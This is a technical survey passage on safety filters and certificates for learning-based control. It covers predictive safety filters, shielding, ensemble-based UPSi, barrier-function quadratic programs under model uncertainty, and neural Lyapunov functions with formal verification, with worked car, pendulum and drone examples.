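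With an exact model, step 2 always has a solution, because the unused part of the last valid plan satisfies every constraint and ends in the terminal set. The filter could replay that part, but solving again lets it stay closer to what the policy proposes while the system moves toward safety.

### Why the rule works under a valid error bound

When the model is wrong, the proof also requires a feedback law that pulls the real trajectory back toward the planned one, shrinking a distance-like function by a factor $\rho < 1$ at every step. The filter never has to compute this law, because its existence is enough to show that the shorter problem has a solution.

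The state and input limits $i$ steps ahead shrink by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\left(1 + \sqrt{\rho} + \dots + \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i-1}\right).$$

As in tube MPC, each step frees some margin, here $\epsilon\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}$ for a state that is now $i$ steps ahead. Under the feedback law, the effect of the last prediction error on that state shrinks at the same rate. If the model error is small enough relative to $\epsilon$, the corrected remainder of the old plan therefore satisfies the constraints of the shorter problem. The same argument applies at each step until the system reaches the terminal set. If the error bound holds at all times with probability $p$, the system satisfies its constraints at all times with probability at least $p$.

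The theorem guarantees only that a suitable error limit exists for each $\epsilon$. To find one, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest simulating the closed loop with random initial states and random models from the learned distribution, and reducing the limit until no simulation violates a constraint. The limit an engineer uses is therefore based on simulations of systems drawn from the same learned distribution that the filter is supposed to guard against.

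The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180° without exceeding 185°. The initial data came only from around the hanging position. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds, the policy brought the pendulum upright without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the limits. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the limits shrink by 38% at the end of the 20-step plan and would shrink to zero from 58 steps on. The error set was a box of one standard deviation, which leaves out about a third of the errors in each component under a Gaussian model, so the absence of violations in this test is weak evidence for the high-probability guarantee.

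If the error bound is false, even the shorter problem may have no solution, and the rule doesn't cover that case. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution. Unlike ordinary soft constraints, this problem drives the state back toward the states where the original filter works. This helps when a constraint violation can be reversed, as when a reactor is slightly too hot, but not after a car has hit a wall.

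### Model predictive shielding

*Model predictive shielding*, Osbert Bastani's term, checks each proposed input by simulation, without solving an optimisation problem. The shield simulates the system under the proposed input, followed by a single fixed backup controller. If the simulated system reaches a known safe state within the horizon, the shield applies the proposed input; otherwise, it applies the backup controller's input.

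For the car, the backup controller is full braking, and the shield rejects coasting at 13 m just as the predictive filter does. But the shield then has to brake with full force, whereas the predictive filter needs only half. The fixed controller can also make a shield reject safe inputs. If a broken-down lorry blocks one lane 9 m ahead and the car needs 10 m to stop, a shield that can only brake finds no safe plan, while an optimiser may find one that steers into the free lane.

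In return, the check needs one simulation and no solver that could fail or run late. Wabersich and colleagues note that the system usually holds its previous input while a predictive filter is computing. At 10 m/s, a car travels one metre during a 0.1 s solve, which is more than the half-metre margin of the car at 13 m.

In this example, weaker braking is always worse, so one simulation with a braking rate of 4 m/s² covers every car with better brakes. Uncertainty is harder for a shield to handle in most systems because they have no single worst model. The shield then needs a tube around its simulation, with a valid error bound, as the predictive filter does.

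### UPSi

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, build a filter called UPSi on an ensemble of neural networks. Each of its $E$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_e$ and a noise covariance $\Sigma_e$ for the next state. UPSi combines them into

$$\bar\Sigma = \Big(\tfrac1E\sum_e \Sigma_e^{-1}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\tfrac1E\sum_e \Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e,\qquad \hat\Sigma = \tfrac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top .$$

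The matrix $\bar\Sigma$ estimates aleatoric uncertainty, $\bar\mu$ is the nominal prediction, in which networks that report less noise count for more, and $\hat\Sigma$ measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagree. A state and input belong to the *certain set* if

$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma)^{-1}\right) \ge \xi,$$

where $n$ is the number of states. The left side is near 1 when the networks agree and near 0 when disagreement dominates.

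Suppose two networks predict speeds of 9.5 and 9.7 m/s, each with a noise variance of 0.04. Then $\bar\Sigma = 0.04$, $\hat\Sigma = 0.01$ and the certainty is 0.8, which is below a threshold of 0.9. With a noise variance of 0.09, the same disagreement gives a certainty of 0.9 and meets the threshold. Because the test measures disagreement relative to noise, a noisy system can pass even when the networks disagree by an amount that would matter near a constraint.

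Inside the certain set, UPSi predicts an ellipsoid around the nominal trajectory. It pushes the old ellipsoid through the linearised dynamics, adds an ellipsoid for new noise, and adds a margin $e_{\max}$ for the linearisation error. In one dimension the radius follows

$$r_{i+1} = |F|\,r_i + \sqrt{q\,\bar\Sigma} + e_{\max},$$

where $F$ is the slope of the dynamics under feedback and $\sqrt q$ is the largest noise, in standard deviations. The filter then solves the usual problem with two requirements. Every ellipsoid must stay inside the constraints and the certain set, and the last one must lie in the terminal set.

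The theorem states that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach. Besides smooth dynamics with known Lipschitz constants, it assumes two properties of the ensemble inside the certain set:

- **Consistency.** The predicted noise covariance is never smaller than the true one.
- **Unbiasedness.** The mean prediction equals the true mean.

Unbiasedness is a strong assumption because it sets the model error to zero wherever the networks agree, so the ellipsoid contains no term for epistemic uncertainty. On a wet road, networks trained only on dry ones can all predict 5 m/s², and the filter then lets the car coast. Frauenknecht and colleagues consider the assumption typically satisfied when the networks have enough capacity, but capacity doesn't help with a condition missing from the data.

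The proof of recursive feasibility additionally assumes that a suitable terminal controller exists and that each new set of ellipsoids fits inside the previous one. In the linear tube construction, this nesting follows from the formulas.

### What the benchmark tested

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the ellipsoids on a simulated cart-pole, using a well-trained ensemble and known constants. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the ellipsoids.

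The version of UPSi in the learning benchmark drops the terms that the proof depends on. It adds variances instead of radii and omits $e_{\max}$. With $F = 1$ and a noise radius of 0.05 per step, the radius after ten steps is then 0.16 instead of at least 0.5. This version also checks certainty only along the nominal trajectory, plans without feedback, softens the constraints, and uses a heuristic to fit its growing terminal set to earlier solutions. When the solver finds no plan, UPSi replays the stored one. Once that runs out, it applies the policy's raw input, which leaves the system unprotected until the solver succeeds again. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these simplifications break the guarantees.

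They compared this version with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter by Gronauer and colleagues (2024) that has no certainty constraint. The pendulum had to avoid part of its circle, the cart-pole had to stay on its track with the pole nearly upright, and a drone with 12 states had to climb without tilting more than 10°. UPSi led to fewer violations during training than XMPSC, most clearly on the cart-pole and the drone, and the policies earned about as much reward as without a filter. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest value across eight random seeds.

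| | Pendulum: UPSi | XMPSC | Cart-pole: UPSi | XMPSC | Drone: UPSi | XMPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a solution | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.42% | 0.65% |
| Inputs changed, evaluation | 11–52% | 0–50% | 46–96% | 0–80% | 81–100% | 0–39% |
| Solver time in seconds | 0.04–0.10 | 0.25–0.96 | 0.27–1.7 | 0.41–9.1 | 10–26 | 4.7–37 |

UPSi finds a plan more often than XMPSC and also intervenes more often. Both results are consistent with XMPSC passing inputs that only appear safe because of model errors. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned UPSi by grid search but used the published settings for XMPSC. With solver times of around ten seconds, UPSi is too slow for a real quadrotor for now.

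The test settings also fall far short of supporting a worst-case claim. On the pendulum, $q = 2.41$ leaves a margin of only $\sqrt{2.41} \approx 1.6$ standard deviations between the nominal state and the limits. With Gaussian noise, a plan that runs along this margin exceeds the limit about 6% of the time.

### What a filtered policy learns

When a filter changes 81% or more of a drone's inputs, it is unclear what the policy has learned. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a common complaint that when a policy doesn't account for its filter, it keeps proposing unsafe inputs, the filter keeps overriding them, and the system oscillates.

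They propose training with the filter in place and treating it as part of the environment. They prove that the best policy in this filtered environment, when run through the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best policy that never violates a constraint. The theorem assumes the ideal filter that Hsu and colleagues describe, which changes only unsafe inputs, so every safe policy remains available. A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.

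An ideal filter requires the true dynamics. If the car really brakes at 5 m/s² and the filter assumes 4, the filter prevents any policy from learning to wait until 10 m to brake. This lost performance comes from uncertainty about the brakes, and only better data can recover it. The theorem also assumes that the filter never changes and depends only on the current state and input. UPSi retrains its ensemble during learning, and the fallback rule depends on when the filter last found a plan, so neither meets these assumptions exactly.

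The theorem does not guarantee that the policy itself is safe. If the filter replaces both coasting and accelerating with half braking, both earn the same reward as half braking, so the reward does not favor half braking over either. If engineers remove the filter after training, the policy may drive straight at the wall.

Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling inside a square wall. One filter worked like a shield, simulating the proposed input and then a learned backup policy until the robot stopped. It allowed no violations in any of five runs per task, but this result depends on the filter's simulation matching the robot's actual motion, which is easy to achieve when the robot is also simulated. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of danger and allowed some violations, though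 fewer than unfiltered training. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. The shield-like filter also made learning much faster on the circling task, probably because the fastest laps run close to the wall and the filter kept the robot from losing attempts to crashes.

*Safety Filtering While Training* by Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2025) provides evidence from hardware, and Frauenknecht and colleagues count it among the real-world successes of filters with physics-based models. According to Oh and colleagues, the study reports that a policy unaware of the filter can cause oscillations, and that filtering during training remedies this and lets the policy learn from fewer samples.

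### Filters as evidence for certification

Certifiers ask how often a system causes harm. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, write the risk as a product that must stay below an accepted level:

$$R_{\text{HB}}\cdot P_{\text{E}|\text{HB}}\cdot P_{\text{C}|\text{E}}\cdot P_{\text{S}|\text{C}} .$$

The risk of severe harm is the product of the rate of hazardous behaviour, the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, the probability that nothing can then control the event, and the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. If a driving policy behaves hazardously once in 100 hours and the three probabilities are 10%, 50% and 20%, the risk is one severe accident in 10,000 hours. A filter that lowers the probability that the event cannot be controlled from 50% to 1% reduces the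 risk to one in 500,000 hours.

Such a reduction is attractive because testing alone can't establish that a risk is very low. Hess and colleagues cite estimates that validating an automated car by driving it would take hundreds of millions of miles. With a filter, part of the safety argument could rest on the filter's assumptions instead of on the policy. Engineers could then retrain the policy without repeating the whole argument, provided the filter, its error bound and the operating conditions stay the same. The standards also require a system to detect when it is leaving its operational design domain and to fall back to a state of minimal risk. A backup plan that ends at rest could provide this fallback.

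It is still unclear how much credit a filter would receive in certification. Hess and colleagues find that earlier work on filters did not examine certification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses supervision functions that keep an AI system within limits, but doesn't analyse particular filters.

The 1% failure rate in the example would be especially hard to justify for a filter like UPSi, which shares its ensemble with the policy. The rate in the formula is the filter's failure rate *in situations where the policy has already gone wrong*. If both learned on dry roads, the policy goes wrong mostly on wet roads, where the filter is wrong too. A filter that fails in 1% of all tests may fail in 30% of these situations. The risk is then one severe accident in about 17,000 hours, which is less than a twofold improvement over using no filter.

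## Barrier-function filters when the dynamics are uncertain

A predictive safety filter searches for a new backup plan at every step. A barrier-function filter instead enforces one inequality at the current state, which limits how fast a barrier function $h$ can decrease, where $h$ is non-negative on the safe set. Engineers can train $h$ as a neural network, but they usually take it as given and learn only the dynamics.

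### The barrier condition and its quadratic program

Many mechanical systems follow continuous-time dynamics of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u .$$

The *drift* $f$ describes how the system moves without input, and the *input gain* $g$ describes how strongly the input acts. Control engineers call such dynamics *affine in the input*. The barrier condition is

$$\dot h = \nabla h(x)^\top f(x) + \nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

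If the condition holds at all times, then $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ never becomes negative. Under this condition, $h$ can fall quickly far from the edge but cannot fall at the edge itself.

The gradual limit keeps the input smooth. Wabersich and colleagues also tried a cruder filter on their simulated pendulum. It passed every admissible input while the state was inside the safe set and switched to a safety controller for 0.01 s whenever the state reached the edge, which made the input chatter.

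At any given state, $f$, $g$, $h$ and $\nabla h$ are just numbers, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality $a^\top u \ge c$ with $a = g^\top \nabla h$ and $c = -\nabla h^\top f - \alpha h$. The filter minimizes $\|u - u^{\text{task}}\|^2$ subject to this inequality. A quadratic objective with linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve very quickly. Without input limits, the solution even has a formula:

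$$u = u^{\text{task}} + \frac{\max(0,\; c - a^\top u^{\text{task}})}{\|a\|^2}\,a .$$

The discrete-time condition is $h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k)$ with $0 < \gamma \le 1$. Yin and colleagues use this form in Shield-MPPI. It usually doesn't give a quadratic program, because the input appears inside $h$. For example, if a robot has to stay at least 1 m from a pillar and $h = \|p\|^2 - 1$, where $p$ is its position relative to the pillar, the safe next positions lie outside a disc, which is a nonconvex set. Designers often use the continuous-time condition instead and solve the quadratic program many times per second.

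### Unknown drift

Suppose the true dynamics are $\hat f(x) + \hat g(x)u + d$, where the model error satisfies $\|d\| \le \bar d$. The error can reduce $\dot h$ by at most $\|\nabla h\|\,\bar d$, so the filter subtracts this amount:

$$\nabla h^\top(\hat f + \hat g u) - \|\nabla h\|\,\bar d \;\ge\; -\alpha h .$$

The margin doesn't depend on $u$, so the problem is still a quadratic program.

For the scalar system $\dot x = u + d$ with model error $d$, let $h$ be the distance from $x$ to its upper limit. Then $\dot h = -u - d$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $h = 0.2$, a filter that ignores the error allows $u \le 0.4$. If it assumes $|d| \le 0.1$, it allows $u \le 0.3$.

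Now suppose the true error is $d = 0.3$ and the task policy keeps pushing toward the limit. The filter applies $u = 2h - 0.1$, so

$$\dot h = -(2h - 0.1) - 0.3 = -2h - 0.2 .$$

The state starts at $h = 0.2$, crosses the limit after about 0.55 s, and settles 0.1 beyond it, at $h = -0.1$.

If the true error exceeds the assumed bound by $\Delta$ (and $\|\nabla h\| = 1$), $h$ can settle no lower than $-\Delta/\alpha$, which here is $-0.2/2 = -0.1$. Control theorists call this property *input-to-state safety*, meaning that a set slightly larger than the safe set is invariant, and the enlargement scales with the unmodelled error. A designer who can tolerate 0.1 beyond the nominal limit can tolerate an error of 0.3. If the system must not hit a wall, the designer has to place the nominal limit 0.1 in front of it.

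Raising $\alpha$ reduces the violation, but the filter then intervenes later and more sharply. With $\alpha = 20$, $h$ would settle at $-0.01$ in continuous time, but a real filter holds each input until its next update. At $h = 0.2$ it would allow $u = 3.9$, and holding that input for 0.1 s would push the state past the limit by 0.22.

Input-to-state safety also requires spare control input. The car that brakes at 4 m/s² when its filter is designed for 5 m/s² has none, so it leaves the set computed as safe even under full braking. The filter's $h$ is not a barrier function for the real car, because the barrier condition at the edge of that set requires braking at 5 m/s². Learning the true braking rate there wouldn't help, because the car still couldn't brake hard enough.

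### Unknown input gain

*Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2021) considers a car that must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind a slower one. With gap $z$ and speed $v$, the barrier function is $h = z - 1.8v$. The model uses a mass of 1,650 kg, but the car's actual mass is 3,300 kg. At the edge of the safe set, a car travelling at 20 m/s behind one doing 14 m/s must decelerate at 3.3 m/s². Ignoring rolling resistance, the filter calculates a braking force of 5,500 N, which slows the real car at only 1.7 m/s², so $h$ falls at 3 m/s. This error grows with the input, so no fixed margin covers it for all inputs.

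Castañeda and colleagues learn the error in the model's prediction of $\dot h$ rather than the full dynamics. To measure it, they divide the change in $h$ over a short interval by the interval's length, then subtract the predicted value. This error is a single number, however many states the system has. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues had used a neural network to learn it in 2020. However, each new barrier function, such as one for a new obstacle, needs a new regression.

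They choose a GP kernel that is itself affine in the input. The GP's mean prediction is then linear in $u$ and its variance is quadratic in $u$. For a single input, if the errors in drift and gain are uncorrelated, the filter's constraint becomes

$$p + w\,u \;\ge\; \beta\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_g^2u^2} .$$

Here $p$ is the predicted value of $\dot h + \alpha h$ at zero input and $w$ is the predicted effect of the input on $\dot h$. Their standard deviations are $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_g$. A *second-order cone constraint* bounds the length of a vector by a linear function. The program is still convex, and a laptop solved it in 7.4 ms on average.

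Unlike a single linear inequality with $w \ne 0$, a cone constraint can have no solution even without input limits. Each additional unit of input adds $|w|$ to the predicted effect and, for large inputs, about $\beta\sigma_g$ to the margin. If $|w| > \beta\sigma_g$, a large enough input always works. If $|w| < \beta\sigma_g$, a solution exists only when

$$p \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{p^2}{\sigma_f^2} + \frac{w^2}{\sigma_g^2} \ge \beta^2 .$$

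Suppose $\beta = 2$, $w = 1$, $\sigma_f = 0.1$ and $p = -0.2$, so the filter has to act. With an exact model, $u = 0.2$ would be enough. With $\sigma_g = 0.4$, the filter needs $u = 1.11$, more than five times as much. With $\sigma_g = 0.6$, the confidence interval for the input's effect runs from $-0.2$ to $2.2$, so a positive input might make things worse, and no input satisfies the constraint.

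With several inputs, one good direction is enough. Let $w$ now be the vector of predicted effects and $\Sigma_g$ its covariance. The filter has a solution if some direction $e$ satisfies

$$(w^\top e)^2 > \beta^2\, e^\top \Sigma_g\, e ,$$

or equivalently, if the matrix $\beta^2\Sigma_g - ww^\top$ has a negative eigenvalue. In words, there must be at least one way to push the system whose predicted effect on $h$ exceeds its uncertainty. The condition assumes that inputs can be as large as necessary. In the example with $\sigma_g = 0.4$, an actuator limited to $|u| \le 1$ would leave the filter without a solution.

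In simulation, the filter with the wrong mass violated the safe distance after about seven seconds. Castañeda and colleagues trained a first GP on the data from that run. They then ran the new filter until its optimization program had no solution, added the data, and repeated. After seven episodes and 189 measurements, the filter completed the drive without a violation and nearly matched one that used the true dynamics. In the learning episodes, the program became infeasible before the car became unsafe. But the violation in the first run would be unacceptable on a road.

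The 95% guarantee in this paper relies on an old formula for $\beta$. With $N+1 = 190$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives a $\beta$ of about 410 even if the information gain is only 1. A filter with a margin this large needs extremely precise data to find any solution. Newer bounds are far smaller, but they still require a limit on the RKHS norm.

### Collecting the data that the filter needs

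Data from a car that mostly accelerates contain little information about its brakes. If the car holds its throttle constant, the data can't separate the throttle's effect from that of rolling resistance. The filter may therefore have no solution when the car first needs to brake.

In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022), the controller monitors the eigenvalue from the feasibility condition while the car drives. When the eigenvalue rises close to zero, the controller applies an input in the best-known safe direction, records the response and updates the GP. The car may therefore brake while the one in front is still far away. In a simulation with no initial data, these measurements gradually enlarged the region in which the filter had a solution.

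The theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set with probability at least $1-\delta$. It assumes that $h$, although designed with the wrong model, is a barrier function for the true system. This assumption fails for the car that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5. The theorem also assumes that the predicted effect of the input never vanishes during the run, which nobody can check in advance. The proof requires test inputs large enough to reveal the gain, and it again assumes that the input has no limit.

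In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) have the controller explore only when the filter is about to have no solution. The controller then applies the input with the highest *upper* confidence bound on $\dot h$, which would be the safest input if the model error were as favourable as possible. If $h$ still falls too fast, the measurement rules out that optimistic prediction and the controller tries again. The method needs no backup controller and no prior model of the input's effect.

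Failed attempts cost distance to the edge, so the method needs a reserve. Its theorem assumes that, with the true dynamics, some allowed input always satisfies the barrier condition with $\varepsilon$ to spare. If the state changes at a rate of at most $L_{\dot x}$ and $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L_h$, then $N$ measurements at intervals of $\Delta t$ can lower $h$ by at most $L_hL_{\dot x}N\Delta t$. The interval must therefore satisfy roughly

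$$\Delta t < \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha\,L_h L_{\dot x}N} .$$

The printed theorem has the inequality the other way round, but according to the paper's explanation, sampling must be fast. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 2$, both Lipschitz constants equal to 1 and $N = 100$, each measurement can take at most one millisecond.

Capone and colleagues showed runs with a sampling interval of 0.01 ms in which a simulated car stopped exploring after about six seconds and a simulated quadrotor after about two, and neither left the safe set. In 100 further simulations per setting, the method failed less often than random exploration, but it still failed when sampling was slow. The required speed is a serious obstacle for hardware, since the cone program of Castañeda and colleagues took about 740 times as long as one of these intervals.

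### When the input acts only through higher derivatives

A barrier function that depends only on position causes a different problem. If $h = s$ is the car's distance to the wall, then $\dot h = -v$, which doesn't contain the brakes at all. The usual solution is to build a second function and impose the barrier condition on it:

$$\psi_1 = \dot h + \alpha_1 h, \qquad \dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2\psi_1 \ge 0 .$$

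If $h$ and $\psi_1$ both start non-negative, they stay non-negative. Engineers call $h$ a *high-order* barrier function and repeat the construction until the input appears.

For the car, $\psi_1 = \alpha_1 s - v$, so the condition $\psi_1 \ge 0$ is a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance. A car that follows this limit brakes at a rate of $\alpha_1 v$, most strongly at the start. If the brakes provide 4 m/s², $\alpha_1$ can be at most 0.4 at 10 m/s, and the car has to start slowing 25 m from the wall, although full braking would stop it in 12.5 m. The function $s - v^2/(2a)$ avoids the extra distance because the brakes already affect its first derivative, but the designer has to know the maximum deceleration $a$.

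Model error can also enter twice. If an unknown term $d(x)$ affects $\dot h$ directly, then $\dot\psi_1$ contains the derivative of $d$, and a bound on $d$ does not bound that derivative. This doesn't happen when wind pushes on a drone, because the wind force first appears in the acceleration, together with the input.

### Learning the residual online

Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, combine a high-order barrier function with a neural network that keeps learning during flight. The true dynamics are $f(x) + g(x)u + d(x)$ with known $f$ and $g$, and the residual $d$ may change over time. In the simulated system, three processes run side by side:

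- The filter solves its quadratic program 100 times per second, with the learned residual $\hat d$ and a margin for its error.
- The network retrains on recent data twice per second.
- Weighted conformal prediction updates the margin ten times per second from data that the current network hasn't trained on, giving recent errors more weight.

Because $d$ depends only on the state, the margin doesn't grow with the input, and the cone constraint isn't necessary. But this assumption also excludes errors in the input gain. For example, a payload that doubles a drone's mass halves the acceleration its thrust produces, and a function of the state alone can't represent that change.

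Conformal prediction needs the network's past errors, but sensors don't measure $d$. Pan and colleagues estimate it from the change in the state between two samples, which makes the bound approximate. They also derive a bound from the state prediction error $q$:

$$\|\hat d - d\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\left(L_d\,l + L_{\hat d}\,\hat l\right) + (L_{\hat d} + 2)\,q ,$$

where $L_d$ and $L_{\hat d}$ are Lipschitz constants of the true and the learned residual, and $l$ and $\hat l$ limit how fast the true and predicted states change. The user has to know $L_d$ in advance.

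The proof uses predictions over a full unit of time, while the algorithm measures $q$ over one sampling step. If $\hat d$ is wrong by a constant 1 m/s², the predicted velocity is wrong by only 0.01 m/s after 0.01 s. For constant residuals both Lipschitz constants are zero, so the formula would bound this 1 m/s² error at 0.02 m/s². In the paper's simulations, the other terms were large enough to hide this problem. The stated coverage of $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the miss rate, also ignores the coverage that weighted conformal prediction loses when the error distribution shifts. Even without these gaps, the coverage guarantee would apply to each moment separately, not to a whole flight.

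In simulation, a robot tried to follow a circle inside a spherical obstacle, so the filter had to intervene constantly. The residual alternately pulled the robot toward the obstacle and pushed it away. With a coverage target of only 60%, the online version had no violations in ten trials and stayed 0.36 m from the obstacle on average. A robust filter without learning stayed 1.59 m away, while the online version with the bound from the theorem stayed 2.62 m away. An adaptive filter that assumes a linear formula for the residual violated the constraint 42.5% of the time, even after tuning.

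They then flew a 38-gram Crazyflie drone in a figure-eight through a 7.6 m/s wind from three fans. The drone had to stay at least 1 m from the centres of two obstacles. The filters with a learned network used the approximate bound with a 90% target. The table gives averages over five trials, with distance measured to the edge of the forbidden zone.

| | Lowest $h$ | Time in violation | Average distance |
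|---|---|---|---|
| Robust filter, no learning | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Adaptive filter, linear residual | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on 500 samples | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first trained on 2,400 samples | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained once | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural Barriers, pre-trained twice | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

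Pan and colleagues measured brief safety violations with the pre-trained filter, although they write that it preserved safety throughout. Most of the violations were shallow. Since $h$ is the squared distance minus 1, a value of $-0.05$ means that the drone was about 2.5 cm too close, and $-0.23$ means about 12 cm. With the learned filters, the drone flew closer to the obstacles than with the robust filter and spent more time in violation. Waiting for 2,400 samples (20 seconds of flight) instead of 500 before using the first network removed most of the violations.

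## Learning Lyapunov and barrier functions together with the dynamics

The barrier-function filters above mostly start from a function $h$ that an engineer has chosen. For a car and a wall, finding $h$ takes a line of algebra, but for a quadrotor with six states and limited thrust it is much harder. Another option is to train a neural network as the certificate, usually together with the controller and sometimes with the learned model.

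Much of this work concerns Lyapunov functions, which prove that a controller $\pi$ brings the system to a target state $x^*$. In discrete time, the conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(f(x,\pi(x))) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x),$$

with a rate $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If they hold throughout a level set $\{V \le \rho\}$, a trajectory that starts there stays there and converges to the target. Such a set is a certified *region of attraction*. Hsu and colleagues point out that it is also a safe set if it contains no failure states. The level set matters, because, as Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, warn, a system can travel arbitrarily far before it returns to the target.

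Older methods look for polynomial Lyapunov functions using *sum-of-squares* optimisation. Chang and colleagues cite proofs that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, which is one reason to try neural networks.

### Turning the conditions into a loss

Chang and colleagues work in continuous time, with the target at the origin. They draw $N$ states and minimise

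$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big(\max(0,-V(x_i)) + \max(0,\dot V(x_i))\Big) + V(0)^2, \qquad \dot V = \nabla V^\top f(x,\pi(x)).$$

A state where $V$ is positive adds nothing to the sum if $V$ is falling there, and adds 0.02 if $V$ is rising at a rate of 0.02. Gradient descent adjusts $V$ and the controller together. The controller starts from a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal controller for the linearised system, because a random start rarely leads to a good controller.

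For barrier functions, Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, average three penalties over sampled states:

- $\max(0,-h)$ at permitted starting states, where $h$ must not be negative;
- $\max(0,h)$ at dangerous states, where $h$ must be negative;
- $\max(0,-\dot h-\alpha h)$ wherever $h \ge 0$, to enforce the barrier condition.

A fourth term keeps the controller close to one that reaches the goal. Without it, a robot could often satisfy the other three by never moving.

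Every true Lyapunov function makes Chang and colleagues' loss zero, but so does the useless function $V = 0$. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, rule this out by building positivity into the formula:

$$V(x) = |\phi(x)-\phi(x^*)| + \|(\epsilon I + R^\top R)(x-x^*)\|_1 .$$

Here $\phi$ is a neural network, $R$ is a trained matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The second term is positive everywhere except at the target, so only the decrease remains to be checked.

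A low loss gives little information about the states between the samples. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) ends the first of its two training stages once the violation rate is below 1% and the set of counterexamples has stopped growing. In six dimensions, a box that fills 1% of the domain is 46% as wide as the domain along every axis. If $V$ rises throughout such a box, many trajectories could pass through it and leave the level set. A low loss is a good reason to attempt a proof, but the network is a certificate only if the proof succeeds.

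### Searching for counterexamples

Chang and colleagues alternate between training and an exhaustive search:

1. Train $V$ and the controller on the current samples.
2. Have a solver look for a state, outside a tiny ball around the target, where $V \le 0$ or $\dot V \ge 0$.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the samples and return to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that no such state exists, stop.

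The solver is dReal, a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that result is a proof. If it returns a state, that state may not be a real violation, because the solver works with a small numerical tolerance. A false violation only adds one more training sample. The search leaves out the ball around the target because $V$ and $\dot V$ both approach zero there, so tiny numerical errors could decide the answer.

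For an inverted pendulum, the Lyapunov conditions held throughout a disc of radius 6 in angle and angular velocity. Sum-of-squares optimisation gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. The disc and the ellipse aren't quite comparable, because the certified region is only the largest level set inside the disc. Across their examples, Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator.

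The larger examples are less convincing. Those for a six-state ducted fan and a jointed robot use slightly relaxed conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the solver proved weaker conditions than the original ones. Solver time also rose from 0.6 for the pendulum to 458 for a two-link robot with four states (presumably in seconds). According to Yang and colleagues, the method struggled beyond two dimensions, and other users reported errors and results they could not reproduce.

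### What verifiers prove and how they scale

An SMT solver can handle sines, products and smooth neural networks, but it doesn't exploit a network's structure and quickly becomes slow. *Mixed-integer programming* exploits the structure of ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. One binary variable per neuron records which case applies, and the remaining constraints are linear. The verifier in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) either proves the Lyapunov condition or returns counterexamples for further training. The dynamics also have to be piecewise linear. A learned ReLU model already is, but an engineer has to approximate a pendulum's sine, and the proof then applies only to the approximation.

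A Lipschitz grid needs no special solver. Let $F(x) = V(f(x,\pi(x))) - (1-\kappa)V(x)$, which must not be positive, and let $L_F$ be its Lipschitz constant. If every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, then $F \le -L_F\tau$ at all grid points guarantees $F \le 0$ at every state. With $L_F = 5$ and $F \le -0.05$ on the grid, $\tau$ can be at most 0.01. If distance is measured along each axis separately, this takes 100 points per axis on $[-1,1]$, which is 10,000 points for two states and a trillion for six. Close to the target, $F$ approaches zero, so no grid is fine enough and the proof again has to leave out a small neighbourhood.

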